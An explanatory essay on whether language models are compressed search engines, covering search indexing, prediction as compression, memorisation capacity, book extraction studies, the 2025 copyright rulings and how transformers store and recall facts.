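# Are language models compressed search engines, and could a search system be intelligent?

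## What does it mean to call a language model a compressed search engine?

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People now ask them questions that they used to type into Google, and the models learned much of what they can answer from the same web that Google indexes. To call a language model a compressed search engine is to say that it is a file far smaller than the web that can return roughly what the web contains. The science fiction author Ted Chiang, writing in the *New Yorker* in February 2023, compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG, an image file that has discarded fine detail to save space. Some researchers go further and hold that these models only retrieve. Others hold that a model stores relations and procedures, and uses them to work out answers that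 no text contained. A related argument arose earlier over IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997 and which critics dismissed as a machine that merely searched.

It helps to follow what happens when a search engine and a language model are each asked, "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses this question to show how a language model works.

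### How a search engine answers

A search engine does most of its work before anyone enters a query. Google describes three stages in its guide for website owners. First, programs called crawlers follow links from known pages to new ones and download what they find. Other programs then analyse each page, group it with pages of similar content, pick the most representative page in the group and store the results in an index, a database spread over thousands of computers. In the last stage, when someone searches, the system finds matching pages in the index and sorts them using hundreds of factors, which can include the user's language and location. Google says the index covers hundreds of billions of pages.

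The matching can be simple. In the classic method that Jurafsky and Martin describe, the program treats a document as a bag of words, ignoring their order, and gives each word a weight. The weight grows with the number of times the word occurs in the document, but ten occurrences count only twice as much as one. It shrinks with the number of documents that contain the word. If a word occurs in *df* documents out of *N*, the program multiplies its weight by log₁₀(*N*/*df*). "Good" occurs in all 37 of Shakespeare's plays, so its multiplier is zero. "Romeo" occurs in one, so its multiplier is 1.57. The program then scores each document by how closely its weights match those of the query. For the query "sweet love", the document "Sweet sweet nurse! Love?" scores 0.747 and "Sweet sorrow" scores 0.078. Newer engines use language models to compute numerical representations of meaning and compare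 those, so a page can match a query without sharing any of its words.

Search based on word matching is easy to cheat. MacKenzie (2025), in *The Future of Search*, recalls that in the late 1990s the owners of porn sites hid popular search words in their pages, so a query about skiing could bring up porn. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, responded with PageRank, which rates a site by the links that point to it and gives more weight to links from highly rated sites.

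For the Darwin question, the search engine returns a list of links to pages, many of which contain the words "Charles Darwin". These pages already existed when the user asked, and the user can open them to check the answer. To find them, the search engine doesn't need to determine who wrote the book.

### How a language model answers

A language model on its own turns an input into an output using numbers inside its network, without looking through any pages. These numbers are called parameters, or weights, and they stay fixed after training.

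Jurafsky and Martin describe how a chat program generates an answer. The program joins the user's question to some standing instructions and splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It replaces each token with a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers. The network processes these lists layer by layer and outputs a probability for each possible next token. After the question about *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" should have a high probability, and perhaps "The" as well. The program picks the most likely token or, depending on a setting called temperature, a slightly less likely one. It adds this token to the text and runs the network again. If it picked "Charles", "Darwin" should now be the most likely next token. The program repeats this until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the response.

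The parameters are set by training, which Jurafsky and Martin liken to a guessing game devised by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. The player guesses a hidden text piece by piece and learns the right answer after each miss. In training, the network plays this game, and after a bad guess an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns much besides grammar, since continuing "The square root of 4 is" correctly requires some arithmetic. Developers then train the model further on instructions paired with good responses, on judgements of which of two responses is better, and on problems with checkable answers.

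The training text cannot fit into the parameters word for word. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) mentions a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. The parameters must therefore hold a small selection of the text, a heavily condensed version of it, or a mixture of the two, which is why the word "compressed" is appealing.

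Jurafsky and Martin's explanation of why "Charles" ranks first gives some support to both sides of the dispute. The training text contains many books and websites about Darwin, and many lists of questions with their answers. But even if it didn't include this exact question, it would probably include others about authorship, such as who wrote *The Dream of the Red Chamber*, and the model could have learned from those what sort of answer follows.

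The scientist and author Gary Marcus objected to the comparison with search engines in *Is ChatGPT Really a ‘Code Red’ for Google Search?*, written within weeks of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Marcus argued that an index is a database that ties keywords to addresses and that engineers can update entry by entry, while a language model learns relations between bits of text and uses them to predict other bits. Marcus tried YouChat, an early chatbot tailored to search, on a friend's request for a British comedy film about orthodox Jews from the early 2000s. It offered *A Mighty Wind* and gave that film's director and year correctly, but the film is not British or about orthodox Jews. Chatbots have improved greatly since, but the error still illustrates a difference from an index, which can return irrelevant pages, but only ones that someone wrote.

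Many of today's chatbots also call a real search engine, which complicates the comparison. The model writes a search request, an ordinary program runs the search, and the text of the pages it finds is added to the text the model continues from. Jurafsky and Martin call the general method retrieval-augmented generation. It gives a model access to recent events and private documents, which its training could not have covered, and it lets the user see where an answer came from. Google's search engine, in turn, now puts an AI-written overview above its links. When a combined system names Darwin, the name may have come from a page it retrieved. The argument over compressed search engines is about the model without search, when it has only its parameters and the user's question to go on.

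### Two meanings of "search"

A search engine retrieves something that already exists. A chess computer instead searches over possibilities. It generates possible moves, considers the replies to them, and scores the resulting positions, so it can choose a move that isn't stored anywhere.

Some definitions of search are broad enough to cover both language models and search engines. *Cognitive Search*, a 2012 volume quoted in *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019), defines search as "the behavior of seeking resources or goals under conditions of uncertainty". That includes remembering a name, looking for food and making a scientific discovery. The definition is reasonable for psychologists, but under it the claim that language models only search rules out very little.

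People who call a language model a compressed search engine use "search" to mean retrieval, and their objection is that the answer was already there. Critics who dismissed chess computers meant search over possibilities. Their complaint was nearly the reverse, that the computer had to examine so many positions to find an answer.

The answer to a multiplication problem does not show whether someone recalled it, worked it out by rules or found it by search. Öllinger and Goel point out in a chapter on problem solving that most adults know the answer to 3 × 4 from memory, while a seven-year-old has to apply rules. If the child knows the rules, she is not searching over possibilities either. She would be searching if she tried 10, 11 and 12 in turn, dealing that many counters into three rows each time until every row held exactly four.

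One program can also do both retrieval and search. *A preliminary analysis of the Soar architecture* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 1991) describes Soar, a system that keeps what it has learned in a long-term memory of rules. At each step it retrieves whatever bears on the situation. If that settles what to do next, it acts. If not, it reaches what the paper calls an impasse, and makes up for the missing knowledge by searching, which means trying out actions and examining the states they lead to. Soar then stores the outcome as a new rule, so that the next time it can retrieve what it previously had to search for. A system that learns this way can't be permanently classified as doing either retrieval or search.

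### Copies, procedures and trial

Morris and colleagues measure what a language model stores about particular texts separately from what it stores about such texts in general. They count the bits needed to encode a text using a model's predictions. The better the model predicts the text, the fewer bits it takes. They first encode the text using a reference model, which stands in for general patterns, and then using the trained model as well. They count the bits saved by adding the trained model as memorisation, meaning information about that particular text beyond what the general patterns supply. They count whatever else the trained model contributes as generalisation.

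Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text that asks for 2¹⁰⁰ and gives the answer, 1267650600228229401496703205376. Thirty-one random digits would take about 103 bits to write down, but a model that can do the multiplication needs to store almost none of those bits and could produce the line without having memorised it. For this reason, and because clever prompting can get a model to print almost any string, they do not accept a model's printing of a training sentence as proof that it memorised the sentence. Their method depends heavily on the reference model. For ordinary text they use a larger model trained on a wider collection that includes the same texts, so anything the larger model has memorised counts as a general pattern.

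With that distinction in hand, the debate comes down to three claims:

- A language model holds copies of answers, and a question brings out the nearest copy.
- It holds relations and procedures in compressed form, such as which author goes with which book or how to carry a digit, and applies them to the question.
- It searches over possibilities, proposing answers or steps, testing them and dropping the bad ones.

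Any of them would account for "Darwin". They come apart over questions whose answers nobody has written down.

Long sums are a good source of such questions. Two eight-digit numbers can be paired in about 8 quadrillion ways, more than five hundred times the 15 trillion tokens of training text in the example above, so almost none of these sums can have appeared in it. A model that stores only copies of its training text should fail on 48,713,926 + 70,555,381 or give the answer to a similar sum, and its accuracy across many sums should depend on how often each one appeared in training. A model that has learned the procedure for addition should reach 119,269,307, and do about as well on new sums as on old ones of the same length. Morris and colleagues say, as an illustration rather than a measured result, that a language model can add two numbers without having seen the equation. If they are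 right, language models store more than copies.

A model that holds relations and procedures can only work out what follows from them. Suppose no text mentions the birthplace of a certain novel's author, but one text names the author and another says where that person was born. A model that holds both relations should be able to combine them. If it is asked for the height of a hill that nobody has measured, nothing it holds implies the answer, so it can at best give a plausible number, wrong in the way that *A Mighty Wind* was wrong. In *Are JPEG and LM similar to each other?*, the machine-learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho observes that a JPEG should not produce a picture unrelated to any original, but that giving probability to things outside the original is central to generalisation. The correct birthplace answer and the invented height are both statements that appeared in no text.

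If a model searches over possibilities, it should succeed more often when it can recognise a right answer and when it can do more work before answering. For example, a model asked for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 54,173,879 may have no rule that leads straight to 6,841 and 7,919, but it can try dividing by one number after another until one works. It can't find the height of the unmeasured hill this way, because it can't check its guesses. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long intermediate work before they answer, have room for this sort of trial and error. A model that has to answer in the very next token has far less.

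It is hard to be certain that an answer was never written down. Nobody can read 15 trillion tokens to check, and companies with closed models do not publish their training data. Jurafsky and Martin say that for a test to be fair, the developers must not have trained the system on the test questions, but outsiders often have to take that on trust.

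## Does a language model contain a compressed copy of its training text?

A language model can compress a text very well without containing it. It can shrink almost any text, because the better it predicts the text, the less has to be written down to reconstruct it. The same number measures how well a model predicts a text and how much it can compress it, and much of the talk of "compressed" models comes from this link.

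### Prediction as compression

Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same language model, and the sender wants to transmit a text in as few bits as possible. A token to which the model gives probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. If a text has three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, it takes 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits.

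Arithmetic coding, which dates from 1976, achieves this. The sender divides the numbers from 0 to 1 among all possible first tokens, giving each a slice as wide as its probability. In one example, the correct token gets the slice from 0 to 1/2. The sender divides that slice among the possible second tokens, and the correct one, with probability 1/4, gets the stretch from 1/8 to 1/4. A third division, for a token with probability 1/8, might narrow the range to the numbers from 15/64 to 16/64. Every binary fraction that begins 0.001111 lies in that range, so the sender transmits 001111. The receiver makes the same divisions with the same model and, at each step, picks the token whose slice contains the number. With less convenient probabilities, rounding adds at most two bits to the whole text.

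This is lossless compression, since the receiver gets back every letter. Training a language model also optimises it for this kind of compression. The training program adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens, and adjusts the model to reduce this total, called the training loss. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) point out in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that the training loss equals the length the text would have if the model compressed it.

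Delétang's group, mostly at Google DeepMind, tested some language models as compressors. Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, compressed small greyscale patches of photographs to 43.4% of their raw size, compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG. It compressed speech recordings to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. Chinchilla was trained mainly on text, so it almost certainly didn't contain copies of the photographs. It must have detected regularities within each patch as it processed the data.

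These percentages leave out the size of the model. Llama 2, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, cut a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, but the parameters take up 14 gigabytes. With them included, the total came to 1,408.9% of the original. A network with only 3.2 million parameters, trained on part of the same Wikipedia file, reached 17.7% with its own size included. But it had learned only Wikipedia, and it more than doubled the size of the images.

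The advantage on text has held up with newer and smaller models. In *Test-Time Steering for Lossless Text Compression via Weighted Product of Experts*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) compressed the same Wikipedia file to 10.05% of its original size using a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters. The common compression program gzip reached 48.07% when limited to the same short chunks. But Wikipedia is a poor test of prediction on new text because developers nearly always include it in the training text.

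### When a compressor is also a predictor

Any compressor can be used to predict text. If adding "u" to a text lengthens the compressed file by one bit and adding "x" lengthens it by seven, then "u" is the more likely next letter according to the compressor. Delétang and colleagues used this method to turn gzip into a text generator. But the predictors researchers have built from compressors do much worse than language models, which would be surprising if compressors and language models were the same thing.

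Mazor, Morgan and Pass proved in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (October 2026) that language modeling and compression are equivalent for one kind of compressor. They call a compressor monotone if, whenever one text comes before another alphabetically, its code does too. Arithmetic coding has this property. Suppose a model's predictions for a source of texts, such as random files from the internet, take on average at most δ bits per text more than the theoretical minimum. The model can then be converted into a monotone compressor within δ + 2 bits of that minimum. Conversely, a monotone compressor within δ bits of the minimum can be converted into a model within δ bits. Both conversions run efficiently.

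The proof of the second half feeds random bits to the decompressor. A text whose code is *n* bits long comes out with probability at least 2⁻ⁿ, so texts with short codes come out often. The remaining problem is to find the probability of each next token without listing every possible text. All texts that begin with the same words are next to each other in alphabetical order, so the random strings that produce them also form one unbroken range. A binary search finds the two ends of each range, and comparing the ranges' widths gives the probabilities.

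For compressors that scramble the order, the answer depends on whether one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and most cryptographers believe they exist. Mazor and colleagues show that if they do, there are sources of text that some compressor shrinks perfectly while every efficient next-token predictor does badly, with a loss that grows in proportion to the length of the text. For example, a text might be a long string of scrambled characters followed by the short key that generated it. A compressor that processes the whole text can keep only the key, but a predictor reading from left to right reaches the scrambled characters first and can't predict any of them. If one-way functions don't exist, even in a slightly weaker form, then any good compressor can be used to build a good predictor.

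So "language modelling is compression" is now a conditional theorem about how well a model does on average over a source of texts, including texts that nobody has written yet. It doesn't imply that the model contains any particular text.

### A model that compresses a text and a model that contains it

In the example with three tokens, the receiver needed both the model and the string 001111 to rebuild the text. With the same model and a different string, the receiver would have got a different text. The six bits are the part of the text that the model could not supply. Llama 2 compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 89 megabytes of such bits, or 8.9% of its original size, and nobody could rebuild the gigabyte from the model without them.

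A model contains a text in the ordinary sense only if almost no extra bits are needed to recover it. The model must give nearly every token of the text a probability close to 1, so that a short prompt is enough to bring out the rest. The same model can contain one text and not another. Llama 2 compressed Wikipedia very well, to about 0.7 bits per character, but that is roughly 3 bits per token if a token is about four characters, which is far too many for the model to recite the text.

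### The photocopier and the orange juice

*ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023) compares ChatGPT to lossy compression, in which the original can't be recovered exactly. It starts with a Xerox photocopier at a German construction company. In 2013, workers there copied the floor plan of a house whose rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy labelled all three rooms 14.13. The computer scientist David Kriesel found that the machine saved space by storing similar-looking regions of a page only once, and it had treated the three labels as similar enough to store as one. Because the copied numbers were sharp, people had less reason to doubt them than if they had been blurred.

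Chiang asks the reader to imagine losing the internet forever and saving a copy of the web on a server with one per cent of the space it needs. The compression algorithm would have to store statistical regularities instead of words, so the owner could ask questions and get the gist but not exact quotations. Chiang thinks ChatGPT is close to this. He sees its false statements as compression artefacts, like the wrong room sizes a photocopier produced when it compressed a floor plan, which can be found only by comparing the copy with the original. He also thinks rephrasing makes ChatGPT seem more impressive, and that people would see it as just a slightly better search engine if it always quoted web pages verbatim.

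However, Chiang also writes that the best way to compress a file of a million worked sums is probably to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator program, which could rebuild every sum in the file and any other sum. The program would be a lossless compression of the file, but it would contain a procedure and no copies of the sums. Chiang denied that language models had worked out those rules. GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI built ChatGPT, was nearly always right on two-digit sums but right only about 10% of the time on five-digit ones, apparently because it did not carry the 1. That was fair evidence in 2023, but later models add five-digit numbers reliably, so for arithmetic at least, the calculator is now the closer analogy.

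Chiang also wrote that the analogy would no longer apply if models began to produce text good enough to train new models, since resaving a JPEG makes it worse each time. He guessed that producing such text would take a major breakthrough. Developers have since widely used model-written text for training. Microsoft's phi-4, from December 2024, learned largely from text that other models had written.

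The computer scientist Lance Fortnow replied a week after the essay with *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a post on the blog *Computational Complexity*. A JPEG is meant to recreate one particular picture, but Fortnow argues that ChatGPT doesn't need to recreate the existing Wikipedia article on a subject, since many other versions would be equally good. He proposes thinking of everything people have written as a random sample of what they could have written. Training removes the randomness, as a juice factory removes water to make concentrate, and generating text adds randomness back, which produces some version of the original.

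Fortnow explains this using Kolmogorov complexity, the length *K(x)* of the shortest program that produces a text *x*. One can split that length into two parts. A program *p* describes a set of *m* possible articles that includes *x*, and another log *m* bits identify *x* within the set, so |*p*| + log *m* ≈ *K(x)*. Arithmetic coding has a similar split, in which the model corresponds to *p* and the transmitted bits, such as 001111, identify the actual text. A chatbot uses the model without those bits and generates text from random ones instead.

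This seems to me the better account of most of what a language model does with ordinary text, though a reader's comment under the post reasonably defends Chiang. If the "original picture" is the knowledge and grammar in the training text, rather than its exact characters, then ChatGPT does recreate it, sometimes incorrectly.

The software engineer Domenic Denicola also objected to the JPEG analogy, saying that it leaves out what happens while a model is running. He borrows the idea of a simulator from an essay by the writer Janus. On this view, the model can simulate many characters in text, and "ChatGPT" is one character that OpenAI has tuned it to produce. As evidence, Denicola showed that a model could fail a word problem as the default assistant but solve it when asked to play a college algebra teacher. He adds that a training objective is a poor description of the system it produces,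 since by that standard people in conversation are only moving their muscles in ways that maximise their offspring. The simulator idea helps to explain why the same parameters give such different answers to differently worded requests, but it doesn't address how much of the training text those parameters hold, which researchers can measure.

### How much text fits

Morris and colleagues also measured models' capacity by training small GPT-2-style networks on random tokens. Random data has no patterns to learn, so a model can improve its predictions only by memorising. Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn from 2,048 possibilities, and so held exactly 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The researchers trained each network on more and more sequences and calculated how many bits its predictions saved in encoding them.

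The models memorized small datasets completely. Past a certain dataset size, the total amount memorized stopped rising, and this maximum grew in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits each. A network with 6.86 million parameters could hold about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 of the random sequences. Storing every parameter with 32 bits of precision instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added precision did not increase storage. These figures are lower bounds, since a better training method might store more.

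At 3.6 bits per parameter, their example of a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. That is about 0.002 bits for each of its 15 trillion training tokens. Llama 2 needed about 3 bits per token to compress Wikipedia, even using what it had learned about English. At that rate, the model could hold about one training token in 1,600. As plain text, the training tokens take up roughly 60 terabytes, about 17,000 times the model's capacity, compared with 100 times the server's capacity in Chiang's example.

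The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter comes from networks with at most about 20 million parameters, so the estimate for 8 billion parameters is an extrapolation. It could be far off without changing the conclusion, because even if every parameter held a full 16 bits, the model would hold less than 0.01 bits per token of training text.

| Quantity, for 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens | Value |
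|---|---|
| Capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter | 3.6 gigabytes |
| Capacity per training token | about 0.002 bits |
| Cost of a Wikipedia token to Llama 2 | about 3 bits |
| Share of the training text that would fit | about 1 token in 1,600 |

Song and Ye (2026), in *Model Capacity Determines Grokking through Competing Memorisation and Generalisation Speeds*, measured a lower capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter. They also used random data, but each example had four random tokens and one random label out of 115 for the network to learn. A label carries less than 7 bits, about a hundredth of what a sequence holds in the other experiment, though the network still has to tell the inputs apart to attach the right label. The networks were tiny, with two layers and roughly 5,500 to 21,000 parameters. Song and Ye trained them with methods that discourage memorising, including weight decay, which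 keeps pulling the parameters towards zero, and dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step. In an earlier version of the paper, they left out dropout for this measurement and got 2.16 bits per parameter. Capacity therefore seems to depend a good deal on how the network is trained, and 3.6 is best read as what a network can hold when training lets it memorise freely.

A model trained on real text can do more than memorise it. Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment on passages from a large collection of web pages, after removing duplicates. As the researchers added text, the networks memorised more of it until they were full. After that, they memorised individual passages less and predicted unseen text better. Morris and colleagues suggest that one explanation is that a network with no room left for separate passages has to store what they have in common.

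They also checked how often a network could finish a training passage from its first 32 tokens. A network trained on very little text could finish all of them, but as the amount of training text grew, the rate fell until it almost exactly matched the rate for passages the network had never seen. The passages it could still finish were ones that anyone who knows English well might finish, such as stock phrases. This is strong evidence that a network doesn't store a copy of texts that appear only once in a very large training collection.

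A network can learn a general rule even when it has room to memorise its training data. Song and Ye trained networks on division problems in clock arithmetic, where numbers wrap round after a prime such as 113, and held back half of the problems as a test. Some networks too small to store the table of answers still got nearly all the unseen problems right, so they had learned something shorter than the table. Somewhat larger networks, which could have stored the table, also learned the rule straight away. Only the largest ones memorised first and learned the rule later, a delay known as grokking. Song and Ye conclude that the outcome depends on which solution training reaches sooner.

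### Text that comes back word for word

Real training collections are full of duplicates. A famous novel turns up in pirated copies, quotations, reviews and study guides, and each repetition gives the model another chance to learn its exact words. A book of 100,000 tokens, at 3 bits each, takes up less than 40 kilobytes. An 8-billion-parameter model that stored nothing else could hold nearly 100,000 such books.

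In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) measured how much of individual books could be extracted from models whose parameters anyone can download. They cut each book into overlapping passages, gave the model 50 tokens, and computed the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. For 42% of the first Harry Potter novel, that probability was at least 50% in Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model from 2024. At a probability of 50%, the model can be used to encode the 50 tokens in one bit, whereas ordinary prose of that length would take about 150. The equivalent model in Meta's first Llama generation, from 2023, reached that probability for only 4.4% of the book. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized far less of most other books, and the share for *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel from 2009, was 0.13%.

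Commercial models can also reproduce books. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract the same Harry Potter novel from four models, all since replaced by newer ones. In long, nearly exact stretches, they recovered 95.8% of it from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3, and 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 before it refused to continue. The low figure for GPT-4.1 doesn't show that the book is missing from its parameters, because developers train models to refuse such requests.

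These results fit the storage arithmetic. The models store nearly complete copies of some very widely repeated books but have far too little space to do the same for typical web pages. Chiang wrote that someone looking for an exact sequence of words in ChatGPT would never find it, which is wrong for the most popular texts.

### The copyright cases

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London reached opposite conclusions, a week apart, on whether a trained model is a copy of its training data. In the Munich case, GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over song lyrics by nine well-known German authors. GEMA argued that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that the chatbot returned large parts of them verbatim in answer to simple queries (Taylor Wessing, *Regional Court of Munich I*, 2025). OpenAI responded that its models do not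 store particular training data and only reflect what they have learned from the whole collection.

The court ruled for GEMA on 11 November. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the judges found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contain the lyrics in a reproducible form, and held that this counts as reproduction in copyright law. European law lets companies copy works for text and data mining. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, explains that the judges applied this exception to assembling the training text but not to training the model itself. They ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany. Lyrics are short and appear on many websites, so they are among the most likely kinds of text for a model to store word for word.

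In London, the photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its complaint about the training because it had taken place outside Britain. The High Court still had to decide whether the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country. On 4 November it ruled that the model was not, because its parameters do not store or reproduce Getty's pictures. The two judgments concern different laws and different kinds of model, and the London court had no example like the lyrics that the model in the Munich case reproduced on request. Their reasoning still conflicts, because the Munich judges accepted that a work is in the model if people can get it out again, wherever in the parameters it may be.

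Neither ruling is final. OpenAI's appeal is before the Higher Regional Court in Munich. Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. On 31 July 2026, GEMA largely won another case in the Munich court, against Suno, a company whose AI generates music. The case covered six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". That judgment is not final either, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the music site laut.de. n-tv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026) reports GEMA's complaint that Suno had stored the songs and used them in such a way that listeners could hardly tell the results from the originals.

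## How does a language model store a fact and find it again?

A language model stores facts in the same parameters that hold its grammar and everything else it has learned, with no separate entry for a subject such as the Eiffel Tower. To retrieve a fact, it processes the words of a question layer by layer until the answer becomes the most likely next token. Since about 2020, researchers have traced how this happens, mostly in models small enough to analyze in detail, and they have corrected some of their early conclusions.

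### From "Eiffel Tower" to "Paris"

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks with a few dozen stacked layers. Each layer adds to the numbers in every token's list in two steps. The attention step brings in information from the tokens before it, and the feed-forward step then processes each token's list separately.

When a language model processes the text "The Eiffel Tower is in", attention in the early layers brings information from "Eiffel" to "Tower", so the list of numbers at "Tower" comes to represent this monument instead of any tower. Feed-forward steps then add attributes of the monument to the list, such as France, iron and Paris. In later layers, attention at the last word, "in", picks out the attribute that fits, a place, and copies it to the list at "in". The final step turns that list into probabilities, with "Paris" as the most likely next word.

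Much of this account comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They gave two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, about 1,200 factual sentences each and blocked the last token from taking in information from chosen words at chosen layers. Blocking the subject's name in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the rest of the sentence cut it by 35% to 45%, at earlier layers. They also took the list of numbers at the end of a name and converted it into the words the model would predict if it stopped there. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's words included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top fifty words for a subject also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it.

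A token can draw only on the tokens before it, so what the model computes at "Tower" can't depend on the words "is in". The model retrieves a set of attributes when it reaches the name and selects from them later. A search engine, by contrast, has the whole query before it looks anything up.

### Keys and values

The feed-forward steps hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that they work rather like a database, in which a key leads to a value. With small constants left out, the calculation is

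FF(*x*) = *f*(*x* · *K*ᵀ) · *V*

Here *x* is the token's list of numbers, and *K* and *V* are tables of parameters. Each row of *K* is a key, and the same row of *V* is its value. Multiplying *x* by the keys gives each key a score for how well it matches, and *f* replaces negative scores with zero. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its score. Suppose a layer had only three keys, which scored 2, −1.5 and 0.5 for the token "Tower". The layer would add twice the first value, none of the second and half of the third to the token's list. If the first value makes words to do with Paris more likely and the third does the same for words to do with iron, the list moves a long way towards Paris and a little towards iron.

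Geva's team tested this on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, with 4,096 keys in each layer. They picked 160 keys at random, found the 25 training passages that scored highest for each, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to wording, such as passages ending in "substitutes", while keys in the upper layers responded more often to topics, such as television shows. The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked word matched the word that followed its key's highest-scoring passage up to 3.5% of the time. That is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but it leaves most values unexplained.

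A database returns the value whose key matches, but in this model a typical input activated hundreds of keys in each layer, between 10% and 50% of the total. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked word differed from the top-ranked word of every individual value. The exceptions often involved very common words such as "the", or very short inputs. So a layer usually builds its output from many partial matches, and we can't point to a single row that holds "Paris".

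Later work has kept the key-value idea but no longer ties it to single rows. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) uses the basketball player Michael Jordan as an example. Some combination of numbers in a token's list represents Jordan, and the parameters link that combination to others that represent facts about him. A single number in the list, or a single key, may be part of many such combinations.

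### Locating a fact and rewriting it

If facts are in the feed-forward steps, it should be possible to find one and change it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried both on the largest version of GPT-2, which has 48 layers. They ran a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded everything the network computed as it predicted "Seattle". Then they ran it again with random noise added to the subject's name, which usually spoiled the answer. In a third run they kept the noise but restored one piece of the original computation, to see how far this brought back the original answer.

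Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the model's original answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the list of numbers at the last token of the name, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Feed-forward steps at that token accounted for much more of the recovery than attention did, 6.6 points at their peak compared with 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward steps in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name.

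They then rewrote facts, using a method they called ROME. It treats one table of parameters *W* as a memory that turns a key *k* into a value *v*, so that *Wk* ≈ *v*. To make the Space Needle's key *k*\* produce a new value *v*\* that leads to "Paris", ROME changes the table to

*Ŵ* = *W* + *Λ*(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ, where *Λ* = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*)

Multiplying *Ŵ* by *k*\* gives exactly *v*\*, because the added term makes up the difference between the old value and the new one. *C* summarizes the keys that Wikipedia text produces, and including it keeps the change small for those keys. In a test on 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

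Successfully editing a fact in one layer is weak evidence that the model stored it there, because the edit can override information in another layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that tracing did not predict which layers were best to edit.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, found a more serious problem with the idea that a fact has a location. They tested 2,000 facts in each of two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, with prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". For each fact they looked for a set of layers that was enough to produce the right answer, but only if every layer in the set was kept. The layers outside the set received data from the same sentence about someone else, such as Bill Gates. On average the process took about six steps in Llama and eight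 in Qwen, and it often skipped layers in between. For more than 80% of facts they found a second set that also worked, usually deeper in the network. It isn't clear whether the models normally use these second routes. Hochman and colleagues call the popular view that particular feed-forward layers hold particular facts "simplistic and misleading".

### Storing a fact is not enough to find it

Each parameter in a model contributes to many facts, so changing one fact can disturb others, unlike changing one entry in an index. This is why ROME needs its correction for other keys. The calculation that produces "Paris" also doesn't record which texts the model learned the tower's location from. Whether outsiders can work that out is a separate problem.

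A model can also store a text completely and still fail to answer questions about it. In the part of *Physics of Language Models* (2023) on storing and extracting knowledge, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on biographies of invented people. When each biography appeared in only one wording, the models could recite it but could answer almost no questions about the person, even after practising on questions and answers about other people. The models could answer when the training text gave each biography in several wordings, with the sentences in different orders.

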